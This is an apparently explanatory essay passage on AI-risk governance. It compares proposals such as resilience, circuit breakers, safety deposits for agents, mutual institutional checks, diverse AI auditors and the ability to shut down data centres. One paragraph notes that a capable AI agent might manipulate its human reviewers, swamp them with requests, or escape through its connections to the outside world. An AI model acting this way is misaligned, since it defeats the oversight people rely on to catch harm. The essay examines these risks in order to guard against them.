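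If the danger comes from machines slowly outcompeting people, as in some of Grace's scenarios, governments could subsidise human involvement or put AI systems at an economic disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and government. They also suggest limiting AI's influence and giving people stronger ways to control institutions. Ordinary safety tests would not detect the problem, since each system might do what its owner asked.

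Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. For example, banks and hospitals could improve their computer security against attacks by people or machines. They oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because these would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. If one of those organisations failed, there would be fewer independent systems to rely on.

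For networks, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. Before taking on a risky task, an agent might have to deposit money it would lose if it caused harm. Automatic "circuit breakers" could slow or stop trading if activity suddenly rose, as some stock exchanges do when prices fall sharply. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner.

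These measures have drawbacks. Agents are useful because they can affect the outside world, but every connection to it is also a way for a dangerous system to get out. Tomašev and colleagues want people to approve important actions, but warn that a capable system might manipulate the reviewers or send them more requests than they could check. Safer agents may also be slower and more expensive, so customers might choose less safe ones unless the market rewarded certified safety.

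Evans and colleagues want institutions to restrain AI as they restrain people. They point out that the most common way of training models to behave well relies on human feedback, like a parent correcting a child, and that this cannot work for billions of agents. In a court, the judge, lawyers and jury have fixed roles and check each other, so the court does not depend on everyone in it being virtuous. Evans and colleagues suggest that a labour department's AI could examine a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's AI could review the risk assessments made by a government AI. People would also have roles in these institutions.

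Such checks work only if the checkers fail in different ways. Suppose two AI auditors each miss 10 percent of dangerous decisions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of those decisions will get past both. If they are copies of the same model and make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing, and 10 percent get through. A government that bought all its auditors from the company they were supposed to audit could have many nominally separate institutions that function as one.

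Policies designed to stop a single giant mind could be worthwhile even though, as Evans and colleagues warn, one may never exist. People reasonably insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on its drawbacks, how likely the bad outcome is and how bad it would be. Being able to shut down a large data centre could be useful against one machine, a million copies or the busiest part of a network.

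Some measures that help against one danger do little about another. Dividing AI among many companies makes it less likely that one system will dominate, but it may increase the competition that pushes people out of their jobs. Keeping AI in a few laboratories might slow that competition but would leave fewer independent systems to resist one that went wrong.

People could also preserve more of their ability to manage without AI. If engineers could still run power stations and water systems by hand, people alone might produce 30 units instead of 10 in the earlier example. They would lose less in a split, and threats to withdraw the machines would be less effective. But this would be expensive, because companies would have to keep training staff for work that machines normally did better.
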